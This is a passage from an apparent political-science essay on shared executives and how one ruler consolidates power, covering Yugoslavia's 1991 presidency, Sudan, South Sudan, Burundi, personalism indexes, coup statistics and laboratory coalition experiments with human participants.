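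The bloc tried to get its fifth vote in March 1991, days after tanks had entered Belgrade to stop a demonstration against Milošević. On 12 March Borisav Jović, the Serbian member and that year's chairman, called his colleagues to a military building. There the defence minister, General Veljko Kadijević, asked them to declare a state of emergency, put the army on alert and disarm the forces that Slovenia and Croatia were building. The proposal got four votes, and Bogić Bogićević, the Bosnian member and himself a Serb, refused to provide the fifth. Kadijević flew to Moscow to ask for support but was promised none, and the proposal failed again on 14 March.

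Jović then resigned, followed by the members for Montenegro and Vojvodina. He later wrote that the resignations were meant to free the army to act without the presidency, but the generals did not act. Within a week the Serbian assembly rejected Jović's resignation, and he returned to the chair. The assembly also dismissed the Kosovo member, Riza Sapunxhiu, who had broken ranks in a later vote.

So the rule requiring five votes did restrain the army, at least for some weeks. The army's officers came from several nations and still thought of themselves as defending a legal order, which probably mattered as much as the rule. But the rule that stopped the bloc from acting also left the presidency unable to act. On 15 May the chair should have passed to Stjepan Mesić, the Croatian member, but he got only four votes, so the country had no head of state when Croatia and Slovenia declared independence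 on 25 June. European mediators had Mesić installed a few days later, when the army was already fighting in Slovenia.

On 3 October 1991 the four members of the Serbian bloc met without the others and claimed the powers of the whole presidency. The other members called this a coup. The four could command the increasingly Serbian army but could not govern Yugoslavia as a whole, and in April 1992 Serbia and Montenegro formed a smaller federation with a single president. Milošević had gained control of half the presidency, and the attempt to use it helped break up the state. Heavy foreign debt and high inflation would have strained any constitution, and so would the end of the Cold War, which removed reasons outside powers had to keep Yugoslavia together.

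### Pacts between armed rivals in Sudan and South Sudan

Yugoslavia's presidents were civilians who quarrelled over a shared army, whereas in Sudan two of the partners had their own armies. Protests led the generals to overthrow the dictator Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, and that August they formed a Sovereignty Council with the civilian opposition. It had five officers, five civilians and an eleventh member whom both sides chose. An officer was to chair it for the first 21 months, followed by a civilian.

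The chairman, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, commanded the army. His deputy, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, usually called Hemedti, led the Rapid Support Forces, a separate force that had grown out of militias in Darfur. On 25 October 2021, shortly before a civilian was due to become chairman, Burhan dissolved the council and arrested the prime minister. Hemedti supported him.

The two commanders now faced each other with no third partner, as Caesar and Pompey had after Crassus died. In December 2022 they signed an outline agreement to restore civilian rule and merge their forces. The army wanted the merger finished in about two years, but Hemedti wanted ten. In February 2023 Hemedti called the 2021 coup a mistake, and war began on 15 April. In the junta model, a weaker partner foresees that he could be purged next and refuses to join the first purge. Hemedti did join, perhaps because he thought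 unarmed civilians could not protect him anyway.

South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir, always formally outranked his rival Riek Machar. Their forces began fighting in 2013, and a first power-sharing government collapsed in July 2016, three months after Machar returned to the capital, Juba. Under a second agreement, reached in 2018, Machar became the first of five vice-presidents in a government that took office in 2020.

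In March 2025 fighters attacked an army garrison at Nasir, and Kiir's government put Machar under house arrest. The government says a general and more than 250 soldiers died, according to Eye Radio's *Court rejects live broadcast and adjournment in Machar trial* (2026). Machar's trial for treason, murder and crimes against humanity began on 22 September 2025. Exactly a year later, Kiir dissolved the transitional government and signed a law that removed every vice-president appointed under the peace deal but kept Kiir in office until after an election, according to Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026). The agreement had provided for a dissolution before the vote, but Abraham Awolich, an analyst quoted in ABC News' *South Sudan president dissolves transitional government ahead of delayed elections* (2026), called the elections a cover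 for "the consolidation of a dictatorship and one-man rule".

Kiir maintains that the 2018 agreement has not collapsed. Estimates of how much of it he and Machar carried out differ widely. Africanews' *South Sudan postpones first general election from December to February* (2026) says virtually none, while EnQuête+'s *Moins de moyens pour l’ONU à l’approche du scrutin* cites an estimate by Christian Aid and its partners of 37 percent by July 2026. Such a percentage doesn't show which provisions are missing, and ABC Color's *El presidente sursudanés anuncia la disolución de su Gobierno* (2026) lists the merger of the armed forces among the important ones that had fallen behind.

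The election is now set for 11 February 2027. Machar was still on trial on 4 December 2026 (Atem, 2026, *Machar tells special court bombardments, security restrictions disrupted Nasir survivors’ evacuation*). He denies the charges. Interim leaders run his party, and their head is also a caretaker minister under Kiir (The Rio Times, 2026, *South Sudan Opposition Rejects Vote Delay*).

This consolidates power within the government in Juba, but across the country it looks more like breakdown. The Rio Times' *Akobo Says It Will Skip South Sudan’s Vote* (2026) quotes a commissioner appointed by Machar's army, who says that the army controls Akobo County, near the Ethiopian border, and that no vote will take place there. EnQuête+ reports 3,250 deaths from political violence between January and late November 2026.

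### How one party came to dominate Burundi

Burundi merged its armies. Hutus are about 85 percent of the population, but Tutsi officers had long controlled the army, and in October 1993 Tutsi soldiers murdered the first elected Hutu president. About 300,000 people died in the civil war that followed. A peace agreement in 2000 and a constitution in 2005 reserved 40 percent of the cabinet and the National Assembly and half of the Senate for Tutsis. No ethnic group could fill more than half of the army.

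The CNDD-FDD, a party of former Hutu rebels, won Burundi's 2005 election. The quotas guaranteed seats to Tutsis but not to the older Tutsi parties, so the CNDD-FDD could fill many of the Tutsi seats with its own Tutsi members. These members met the quota, but their careers depended on the ruling party. At first the law protected other parties, because important bills needed two thirds of the votes and a party with enough support could claim cabinet posts. Opposition parties boycotted most of the 2010 elections, which gave the CNDD-FDD far more than two thirds of the seats. A new constitution in 2018 kept the ethnic quotas but let ordinary laws pass by simple majority and ended the smaller parties' claim to cabinet posts.

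The Standard's *Burundi opposition leader barred from national polls* reports that the party won all 100 seats contested in 2025. AllAfrica's *Burundi* (2026) reports that the electoral commission barred the party's main opponent, Agathon Rwasa, from the May 2027 presidential election on 27 November 2026, and that the Constitutional Court rejected his appeal on 1 December.

Power in Burundi has passed to one party, though not clearly to one person. President Pierre Nkurunziza seemed to be heading for personal rule when he took a third term in 2015 and survived a coup attempt, but he stepped aside in 2020 and died before his successor, Évariste Ndayishimiye, took office. In 2022 Ndayishimiye dismissed a powerful prime minister, whom a court later sentenced to life in prison. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far Ndayishimiye can act without the generals in his party.

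Lijphart's critics can point out that Burundi's quotas, which guaranteed posts to each community, did little to keep politics open. But they did reduce the danger of ethnic conflict. After decades of ethnic massacres, the country's main conflicts since 2005 have mostly been between or within parties rather than between Hutus and Tutsis.

### Why separate armies both protect and threaten

A partner who keeps an army is hard to expel. Machar's forces could not prevent his arrest in Juba, but they have kept Kiir from taking over the whole country. In Lebanon, the Shia movement Hezbollah kept its weapons after 1990 when other militias gave up theirs. When the cabinet tried to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network in 2008, its fighters seized much of west Beirut. The settlement that followed gave Hezbollah and its allies enough ministers to block major decisions.

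The same weapons make war possible, and giving them up is dangerous for whoever does it first. Suppose the weaker of two partners has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now, and war would permanently destroy a quarter of the value of ruling. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 percent of the original value, every year, so he will want at least a 30 percent share to keep the peace. If he hands over his troops and his chance of winning falls to 10 percent, his partner needs to give him only 7.5 percent. A promise to keep giving him 30 percent is therefore hard to believe.

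Giving the weaker partner a large share in advance may not help. Even if he received everything in the first year and 7.5 percent afterwards, he would do better to fight now if he valued each year at more than about 76 percent of the year before. Patience, which makes a trio stable in the junta model, here gives a partner who is about to lose his army a reason to attack. This may explain why Hemedti asked for ten years rather than two, and why Burhan refused to accept a second army for another decade.

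The political scientist Barbara Walter argued in the 1990s that former enemies need an outsider to protect them while they disarm. The cases are broadly consistent with this.

| Country | Who held armed force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | The British state; the IRA had disarmed by 2005 | Repeated suspensions, no return to war |
| Bosnia | Three armies, merged by 2006 with foreign troops present | The presidency lasts, with deadlock |
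| Burundi | One merged army, divided equally by ethnic group | One party dominates |
| Cyprus | Secret armed groups in both communities | Breakdown in 1963 |
| Lebanon | A weak national army and many militias | Breakdown in 1975, a revised bargain in 1989 |
| Yugoslavia | A federal army and the republics' own forces | Breakdown in 1991 |
| Sudan | An army and a rival force; the civilians had none | A coup in 2021, war in 2023 |
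| South Sudan | Two armies that never fully merged | Wars in 2013 and 2016, removal of the vice-presidents in 2026 |

Every breakdown in the table involved at least two armed sides, but this is partly by definition, because a civil war needs them. Partners who distrust each other most are also the least willing to merge their forces, so separate armies may be a symptom of the distrust that leads to war as well as a cause of war. Merging the armies also shifts the danger to whoever commands the merged force. Bosnia's three presidents command its army jointly and by consensus, so any one of them can do almost nothing with it alone. Burundi's army answers to a president from the dominant party. Half its members are Tutsi, and they are safe only as long as their share of the officers gives them some say in how he uses it.

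## Statistical studies of shared and personal rule

Sudan, Cyprus and Yugoslavia are among the best-known attempts to share power, partly because they ended in war. A council that governed quietly for twelve years and then made way for an elected successor attracts much less interest. A list of collegial executives drawn from memory or general histories will therefore include too many that collapsed.

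Suppose that 100 colleges have existed and that one member took control in 20 of them. If historians remember all 20 but only a quarter of the other 80, their list has 40 colleges, and half of those ended in single rule, although the true share is a fifth. A researcher who counts only offices can also make the opposite error, by recording a college as a survivor when one member rules in practice.

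A rate of consolidation must also be stated over a period of time, such as a year. If half of all colleges ended in single rule, the risk was about 10 percent a year if the average college lasted five years, but about 1 percent a year if it lasted fifty. Colleges that still exist are hard to include because nobody knows how they will end, but leaving out long-lived ones such as the Swiss Federal Council would make shared rule look shorter-lived than it is.

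Founders often create collegial executives where rule by one person has already become unacceptable. The French did so after Robespierre, and Stalin's heirs divided his powers after his death. This could bias a comparison of shared and single rule in either direction. People who have suffered under one ruler may guard against another, which would help shared rule last. But rivals who cannot tolerate one another in the top post may end up fighting under any constitution. To isolate the effect of the number of rulers, a researcher needs to compare countries that chose a collegial executive with similar countries that chose a single one. Altman tried to construct such a comparison for Uruguay.

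Too few governments have been led jointly by legal equals for most statistical methods to work, so researchers have studied dictatorships instead. There they can compare hundreds of leaders and ask how much each depended on his colleagues.

### How researchers measure personalisation

The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built the most widely used index of personalisation in dictatorships, which covers 1946 to 2010. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe its eight indicators in *Personalism in Dictatorships*. Coders assess each indicator for every dictatorship in every year.

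| Party and government | Army and police |
|---|---|
| Access to office depends on loyalty to the leader | The leader personally controls the security forces |
| The leader created a new support party after taking power | He promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire |
| He controls appointments to the party's executive committee | He creates a guard, paramilitary unit or other force loyal to himself |
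| That committee is absent or approves whatever he decides | He imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |

The index combines the answers using an item response model, a technique from educational testing that treats the indicators like exam questions and personal power like a student's ability. The chance of a "yes" on indicator *j* is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(θ − *b*ⱼ))), where θ is the leader's personal power that year, *b*ⱼ is the level of power at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and *a*ⱼ measures how sharply the indicator separates strong leaders from weak ones. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, a leader with a θ of 0 has a 12 percent chance of a "yes", and one with a θ of 2 has an 88 percent chance. The model estimates θ, *a* and *b* together from the answers, and indicators with a high *a* count for more. The published scores run from 0 to 1, with an average of about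 0.37.

Gandhi and Sumner (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*, start from the fact that the elites who bring a dictator to power can also remove him. Their index uses a similar model with different indicators, including purges of soldiers and civilians, cabinet changes, the ruler's relatives in power, and whether the executive is a collective body. The last indicator makes the index awkward for testing whether collegial executives give way to single rule, because a leader raises his score by definition if he abolishes the college but not if he keeps it as a façade. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda prefer the index by Geddes and her colleagues, citing case comparisons in which it better captured the steady rise of many dictators.

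Both indexes depend on visible actions, so they can miss a leader who dominates without taking any. Lee Kuan Yew, who ruled Singapore for 25 years after independence, has the lowest score in the Geddes data, zero. His only recorded move was to promote loyal officers. His party did not count as a new one because he had helped found it years before he took power. Brezhnev made none of the eight moves in 18 years, although he clearly gained power over his colleagues.

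Even Mao Zedong's consolidation of personal power is hard to date. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, cites historians who say that Mao took account of other interests in the system before 1958 and later overrode them. In the data that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda use, he takes personal control of the military only in 1964. A study of the years just before or after consolidation could reach different conclusions depending on which date it used.

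Gaps in the record are another problem. A separate index, also called *Personalism in Dictatorships*, draws on Wikidata, a public database, and on national constitutions. It starts from 2,090 spells in office since 1946, about 1,075 of which match a Wikidata entry, and ends with 497 autocrats. According to its documentation, obscure autocrats are more likely to be missing than famous ones. If Wikidata has no information on an indicator for a leader, the index records a zero, so an undocumented power grab is scored the same as no power grab.

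An older approach puts each regime into one category, such as military, party-based or personal, for as long as it lasts. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* treats party dominance, military rule and personalism as separate dimensions that can change from year to year. On this view, China's regime could become more personalist under Xi while remaining a party state.

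*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) has since provided a yearly index of personalism in the world's democracies from 1991 to 2020. Researchers can use it to follow the same country over time, which they could not do with country experts' older impressions that prime ministers and presidents had grown stronger.

### How often leaders gain personal control

About four fifths of the 466 dictators whom Escribà-Folch and Timoneda studied made at least one of the eight moves towards personal control. The 93 who made none lasted only 2.7 years on average, excluding Brezhnev and Burkina Faso's Sangoulé Lamizana, so some may have lost power before they could try.

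The four-fifths figure does not measure how many leaders consolidated power, because the data count moves whether or not they made the leader safe from his colleagues. Almost any new leader appoints some people he trusts. The sample also includes heirs to family dictatorships, who never began as one of several equals. Most leaders also did not go far. Of the 287 dictators who began with one of the six most common military moves or pairs of moves, 196 never made a second, and their average score was only 0.26.

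| First move against the military's independence | Dictators | Acted in first year | Average years in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | 139 | 84% | 9.3 |
| Loyal appointments and control of the security forces | 46 | 91% | 12.5 |
| Loyal appointments and purges | 43 | 95% | 8.9 |
| Control of the security forces | 42 | 81% | 11.5 |
| A new paramilitary force | 10 | 70% | 12.5 |
| Purges | 7 | 100% | 3.7 |

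Most leaders began with appointments, usually within a year of taking office. On the civilian side, too, 166 of 209 leaders began by making posts depend on loyalty. Only seven started with military purges alone. This order resembles Stalin's rise and Svolik's model of small steps more than the immediate expulsion in the junta model. But the comparison with the junta model is loose, because the coders recorded a purge only when officers were imprisoned or killed, and would not have counted a committee quietly voting a member out.

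The 29 dictators whose second military move was a purge lasted 16 years on average, and the eight of them who had begun with both loyal appointments and control of the security forces lasted almost 23. Their long rule may not be a result of waiting to purge, since a leader can make a second move only if he is still in office. The 29 waited almost six years on average between their first move and the purge, so they had already outlasted many other dictators before it began. They stayed for about eight or nine years afterwards, close to the average dictator's whole time in office of 8.8 years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda leave open whether personal power lengthens a leader's rule or long rule gives him time to acquire it.

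The circumstances before the first move may matter more than the order of the moves. Geddes and her colleagues argue that a divided group of allies is easy to dominate because the leader can bargain with each faction separately and give less in return for its support. Other research that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda review finds more personal rule where oil income rises, probably because a leader with his own money needs fewer allies. Foreign backing and failed coups can also help him. A failed coup gives him a reason to act against his colleagues and leaves them temporarily less able to threaten him.

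Explanations of this kind mostly concern leaders who start with some advantage over their colleagues. Cheung (2024) asks in a doctoral dissertation how seemingly weak leaders dismantle the limits that elites place on them. This is the more important question for a collegial executive, whose members have often chosen a colleague as chair because he looked weak.

### How dictators lose office

Svolik collected data on the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He excluded natural deaths and exits that followed a lawful procedure, such as an election or a hereditary succession. The cause of the leader's fall was clear in 303 cases.

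| Unconstitutional exit | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The pattern remains when Svolik leaves out leaders who lasted less than a year. It supports Tullock's view that a ruler has most to fear from people who already share his power. Svolik calls all 205 removals coups, even those in which soldiers took no part, and he includes the fall of Khrushchev. Another researcher might have left that case out as a lawful vote by a ruling body, since the Central Committee accepted Khrushchev's resignation. Reclassifying a few such cases would not change the overall result.

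A leader removed by insiders had usually not become an established autocrat, one whose allies can no longer threaten him. But power-sharing does not always survive his removal. The plotters may restore joint rule, as those who removed Khrushchev did for a time, or one of them may rule alone, as Zine El Abidine Ben Ali did from 1987, when he removed Tunisia's president, until 2011. Coup counts therefore show how often colleagues check a leader, but not whether shared rule follows.

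Svolik expects personal autocracy to be rare, because a leader has to survive several dangerous steps to reach it, but to appear in every kind of dictatorship. Leaders who reach it are usually not removed by their inner circle. Foreign troops overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. The risk of a coup falls the longer a leader stays in office, as Svolik would expect if surviving leaders gradually became too strong for their allies to remove.

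The average risk could also fall because some leaders are safer than others from the start. Suppose that half of all new dictators face a 40 percent risk of removal every year and the other half a 5 percent risk, and that neither risk ever changes. The average risk in the first year is 22.5 percent. Five years later, most of the vulnerable leaders have been removed, about nine tenths of the survivors belong to the safer half, and the average risk is about 8 percent, even though no leader has gained power. To distinguish this explanation from Svolik's, researchers have to track the power of individual leaders, which is one reason the yearly indexes are useful despite their faults.

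Plotters have also faced a high risk. Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that 236 coups succeeded and 235 failed in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014. People presumably attempt a coup only when they think they have a reasonable chance, so a typical group of worried allies would probably fail more than half the time if it tried. This helps to explain why colleagues let small power grabs pass.

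### Do juntas usually end in one man?

Military regimes tend to be shorter-lived than other dictatorships. Kim and Kroeger, in *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule*, divide these regimes into collegial ones, where officers rule together, and personal ones, where one officer dominates. They find that only the collegial regimes are unusually fragile, and that this is because they are more likely to democratise, not because they are more likely to give way to another dictatorship.

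Their leaders also face a higher risk of both regular and irregular removal than other autocrats. When colleagues force a leader out, they tend to replace him and keep the regime, as Argentina's junta did with Viola in 1981. Power-sharing can therefore be working even when leaders change often, because a leader's colleagues can still dismiss him.

Kim and Kroeger think these results favour theories in which officers care most about keeping the armed forces united. An officer can return to barracks and keep his career if the military gives up power, while a party boss who loses power may have nothing to return to. If officers disagree about whether to keep ruling, nearly all of them may do better by giving up power together than by fighting one another. The junta model assumes that an expelled member gets nothing, so it leaves out the option of a joint retreat.

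Claus, like Tullock, holds that tyrannies by committee tend towards rule by one person. Kim and Kroeger find that many juntas end in elections, which counts against the stronger claim that juntas normally end in rule by one person. Their findings do not show how many juntas first pass to one man, because a regime already under one man's rule may no longer count as collegial.

Suppose that ten juntas seize power. In four, one officer gains control within two years. Of the other six, five later hold free elections and another dictatorship replaces the sixth. A researcher who classes the first four as personal regimes will correctly find that five out of six collegial regimes democratised. Tullock could look at the same ten juntas and say, also correctly, that four came under one man's rule.

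Reclassifying a single case, such as Chile, changes both rates. Chile counts as a junta that consolidated if Pinochet's government is considered personal, but as a collegial regime that democratised if one accepts Barros's account of the other commanders' powers. A better test would follow every junta from its first day and record each change in the balance of power between its members, including changes that left the legal form untouched. The yearly indexes could in principle be used for this, although their indicators were designed to describe one leader's control of a regime rather than the relations among four commanders.

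Collegial rule and democratisation may also share a cause. Officers who plan to hand over power soon may choose to rule as a committee because none of them wants to govern for long. If so, their plan to leave causes both the collegial rule and the later election, and giving another junta a collegial constitution would not make it more likely to democratise.

### Succession rules and posts for rivals

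Collegial regimes are rare, but most dictatorships have institutions that appear able to restrain a leader. Between 1946 and 2008, autocrats had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time, according to Meng, and 93 percent of autocracies had a constitution. Yet 44 percent of leadership changes in those years were not peaceful. Because these institutions are so common, their presence cannot explain why some regimes survive the loss of a leader and others do not.

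Meng compares Tanzania with Guinea. Both were one-party states after independence, with legislatures and regular elections. Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and name the vice-president as successor if a president died. Presidents kept the important cabinet posts filled and rarely moved the vice-president. Julius Nyerere, the first president, retired in 1985, and the same party still governs.

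In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré had no term limit and no clear successor. He left the posts of prime minister and defence minister out of his cabinet for more than half his time in office. The defence ministers he did appoint lasted less than three years on average. After he died in 1984, the army seized power before anyone could finalise plans for the succession, and immediately dissolved the party and the legislature.

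Meng argues that a rule restrains a leader only if it changes who has power. A defence minister who stays in his post gains contacts and influence over the army. A named successor gives discontented colleagues one person to rally behind, so they no longer need to agree on a challenger in secret. Because these appointments strengthen a potential rival, they make the leader's promise to share power believable. By this standard, a politburo whose members can lose their jobs at any moment does not restrain the leader, even if it meets every week.

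Meng's own data cover 46 African countries from 1960 to 2010. Leaders who came to power in a strong position, such as popular founding presidents, had little reason to accept limits on their power. Because weak leaders accepted these limits more often, Meng compares weak leaders with one another. Those who gave others real posts and set rules for succession faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than those who did not.

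This is among the best evidence that sharing power can help the person who shares it. Some doubt remains because two leaders who look equally weak may differ in ways the data do not capture. For example, one may have allies who trust each other, which would make both power-sharing and a long tenure more likely. Power-sharing rules can also fail after working for decades. Meng uses China as an example of an institutionalised dictatorship, but Xi overturned its term limit and left the succession open.

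The findings on succession are probably more useful than those on cabinet posts for understanding collegial executives, because their members already hold power of their own but are still vulnerable when a seat becomes vacant.

### Which forms of power-sharing protect democracies

Benjamin Graham, Michael Miller and Kaare Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, studied power-sharing in democracies around the world from 1975 to 2015. They distinguish three kinds of rules that are often treated as one. Inclusive rules guarantee groups a place in government, for instance through ethnic quotas. Dispersive rules move power to regions, as federalism does. Constraining rules limit what any office-holder can do, through independent courts, civilian control of the army and protected rights.

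| Form of power-sharing | After civil conflict | In other democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Helps democracy survive | No clear benefit |
| Dispersive | Makes democracy less stable | No clear benefit |
| Constraining | Helps democracy survive | Helps democracy survive |

The results fit Burundi, where the ethnic quotas outlasted the rules that protected opposition parties. Constraining rules apply to whoever wins, so a ruling party cannot satisfy them by filling reserved seats with its own members. Dispersive rules may be dangerous after a war because they can leave former rebels in control of territory, money and police.

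It is harder to know how much of this is cause and effect. Countries often adopt ethnic quotas after especially bitter wars, so a simple comparison could make quotas look less useful than they are. The same kind of comparison could overstate the value of independent courts. They may protect democracy, but they may also partly be a sign of a healthy one, since politicians who already accept limits on their power are more likely to leave judges alone. Democratic survival is also a different outcome from shared rule. A country with one powerful president counts as a success if its elections stay free, while an undemocratic college counts as a failure even if no member dominates it.

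Weak states often lack courts or armies that could enforce such limits. In *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, Philip Roessler and David Ohls (2018) argue that rival groups there will share power without an outside enforcer only when each side can threaten the capital if the other shuts it out. They test this on ethnic groups in Africa, judging a group's ability to threaten the capital by its size and how close its members live to the city. Rulers were more likely to share power where both their own group and the rival group were strong by this measure.

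In this reasoning, a ruler who excludes a rival risks civil war, while one who brings him into government risks a coup, because it is easier to seize power from inside. For example, if admitting a rival creates a 10 percent yearly risk of a coup, the ruler does better to exclude a distant rival who would have only a 3 percent chance of taking the capital by force, but to share power with a large group just outside the city that would have a 25 percent chance. The rival has to make the same calculation, so taking all the power is less attractive to him if the ruler's group could fight its way back after a coup.

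This balance resembles the one in the junta model, but it can hold between two sides as well as three, because a group that loses office keeps its members and its ability to fight. That assumption seems realistic for large ethnic groups, but less so for a politician whose power comes only from his office.

A balance of threats can lead rivals to share power but still leave them in danger. Burhan and Hemedti both had troops in Sudan's capital when war began there in April 2023, though they led rival armies rather than ethnic groups like those Roessler and Ohls studied.

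Roessler and Ohls's argument also affects how to read statistics on coups. If rulers mostly share power with rivals strong enough to threaten the capital, governments that share power will contain more dangerous people than others. They could then suffer more coups even if sharing power with these rivals lowered the overall risk of violence. A fair comparison would be with governments that excluded equally strong rivals, and it would count civil wars as well as coups.

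## Experiments with people and with groups of AI agents

Experimenters can make one member of a group slightly weaker and compare the results, which historians can't do with a real junta. They assign power and rules at random, so differences between groups are unlikely to reflect who chose to share power, which is the main problem with the statistics on dictators. However, power in a laboratory is a number on a screen, and the prize is usually a few dollars.

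### Expelling colleagues for money

In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, Jandoc and Juarez (2019) tested the junta model almost directly. They recruited 132 students at the University of Hawaii and put them in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. A member drawn at random proposed a coalition, which formed if members with more than half of the power voted for it. Anyone left out was eliminated, and the survivors could then expel one another in the same way. Those who remained at the end split a pot, usually $5, in proportion to their power. The groups played 536 paid games, and the computer reshuffled partners and powers after each one.

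No player outweighs the other two, so the junta model predicts that all three will stay. This happened in only about 30 percent of the early games and 40 percent of the later ones. In the first few games, at least half of the groups ended with one player taking the whole pot.

Much of this was due to the weakest players. About half of them accepted when a stronger player offered a pair, although the stronger player could then dismiss them. They had less reason to accept than an impatient junta member would, because the game paid only at the end, so joining a purge brought no temporary gain. But accepting could be reasonable, since some pairs did last. Player 20 received $1 if all three stayed and $1.82 in a lasting pair with Player 35, so the pair was the better choice if the chance of being kept was above 55 percent.

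The stronger players profited from this willingness. Player 35 could expect $2.84 from proposing a two-player coalition with Player 20, compared with $1.80 from proposing that all three stay. If enough players fail to foresee the next purge, even a player who does foresee it does better by proposing to exclude someone.

The opening proposals also bear on whether strength protects a member, a question on which the formal models disagree.

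| Proposer | Keep all three | Leave out 20 | Leave out 35 | Leave out 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 20 | 60% | – | 6% | 34% |
| Player 35 | 20% | 7% | – | 73% |
| Player 45 | 33% | 27% | 40% | – |

If all three players propose equally often, about 36 percent of opening proposals leave out the strongest player, 15 percent the middle one and 11 percent the weakest. One reason to leave out the strongest is that a weaker partner takes a smaller share of the pot. *Too Big to Prevail*, a working paper on coalition experiments, suggests another. If partners divide the prize only after they have formed a coalition, some members can demand a new split, and being too strong can hurt a player. The paper reports experimental support for this. Player 20 was weak but still at risk, because a stronger partner could take everything in the next round.

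Jandoc and Juarez raised the pot to $20 or $50 for the last game of some sessions. All three players stayed in 62 percent of the $50 games, compared with 40 percent of the last games with smaller pots. This difference is statistically significant in a regression on individual games but not in a comparison of whole sessions, of which there were only 11. This is weak evidence that people plot less when more is at stake, and the stakes in a real junta are far higher than $50.

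### Who keeps control of the agenda

A member of a college can also gain an advantage without expelling anyone, by controlling what the others vote on. *Persistence of power* (Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman, 2020) studied this with 105 students at New York University. Groups of three divided a budget of 200 tokens, and after each budget there was a 70 percent chance of another. One member, the agenda setter, proposed a division and needed one other vote to pass it. In half of the sessions, a computer drew a new agenda setter at random for each budget. In the other half, the group voted after each budget on whether to keep the current setter.

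In theory, if players ignore earlier rounds, the setter will take 147 tokens, give 53 to one partner and then lose the vote, because both other players would prefer a new draw. In the experiment, the same person controlled the first four budgets in 91.7 percent of the groups that voted, compared with 8.8 percent of those with a random draw.

Agenda setters kept their position by treating at least one colleague well. In the groups that voted, 58 percent of the budgets that passed immediately were divided between only two members, more than half of them equally. The setter usually kept the same partner from one budget to the next, so the remaining member could repeatedly get nothing. When the setter changed at random, 72 percent of budgets were divided among all three members, most of them equally.

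The setter kept power but did not consolidate it. The setter needed a colleague's vote for every budget and could not use the tokens from one budget to make the next vote easier to win. In Svolik's terms, the setter remained contested and could not become established. But the experiment suggests that a rotating chair, such as the Swiss presidency, protects the member whose vote is not needed for a majority.

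Outcomes varied under this voting rule. The group settled on equal shares for all three members in 27 percent of cases, and on equal shares for two in 31 percent. Members could message each other before each proposal, and the outcome seems to have depended a lot on what they agreed at the start.

### Why voters remove checks

The players in these experiments held power themselves. Voters often enforce power-sharing from outside, but they sometimes remove the checks that protect them. To find out why, Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2020), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, ran an experiment with 243 people in Uruguay, where voters had abolished the governing council in 1966 after years of deadlock.

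Each participant played a voter and chose between two rules in 14 situations. Under checks and balances, a reform passed only if the executive and the legislature both proposed it. Under special powers, the executive's proposal always passed, but the voter lost 24 points to the resulting corruption, or 96 in one of the seven treatments. The voter lost 80 points if the policy did not suit the circumstances.

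Participants did not know whether the reform was good, only the chance that it was, which was 90 percent in some treatments and 20 percent in others. They also knew whether each branch always favored reform, always opposed it, or was neutral and proposed whatever was right. When there was no deadlock, special powers were never worth their cost, and participants chose them about 10 percent of the time. The table shows how much this share rose when the legislature blocked a reform.

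| Deadlock | Expected gain from special powers at the lower cost | Rise in share choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral executive, legislature opposed to all reform | 56 points | 49 percentage points |
| Both branches biased, reform probably good | 40 points | 31 percentage points |
| Both branches biased, reform probably bad | −72 points | 19 percentage points |
| Neutral legislature blocks the reform | −104 points | 10 percentage points |

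Participants loosened the checks most often when doing so would help them, so they paid attention to the merits. But deadlock also made special powers more popular when the reform was probably harmful, and even when a neutral legislature had in effect revealed that it was harmful. Confusion does not seem to explain this, because participants answered 88 percent of the factual questions correctly at the first attempt. Most participants still kept the checks in both harmful cases.

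Forteza and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have encouraged the overreaction by asking participants in every situation whether there was deadlock, but they argue that real presidents complain about obstruction much more forcefully. Presenting the choice in political language, or calling the cost corruption, made no statistically significant difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

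Voters may remove checks to make a president harder to bribe, as well as to end deadlock. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, start from three referendums that strengthened presidents. The new constitutions won 72 percent of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, 64 percent in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009. The economists argue that because checks limit how much a president can take for himself, he will accept a smaller bribe from a rich elite to stop redistributing money to the poor than he would without them.

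Suppose a president with no checks gives the poor 70 and keeps 30. A president under checks gives them 100 unless the elite bribes him, in which case they get nothing. The poor do better on average without checks if the chance of a bribe is above 30 percent. This reasoning may also apply to colleges whose members gain little from office, such as the ephors, whom Aristotle accused of taking bribes.

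The evidence for the bribery argument is suggestive. In a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, poorer people and supporters of redistribution were more likely to back a president who closed the legislature in places where the elite seemed to control politics than in stronger democracies. But one sign used to identify elite control was a recent reform that strengthened the president, which is close to what the theory is meant to explain. Forteza and colleagues object that voters also gave sweeping powers to presidents whose pro-market policies the elites supported. Their own theory of deadlock covers both kinds of president.

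### What a two-hour session leaves out

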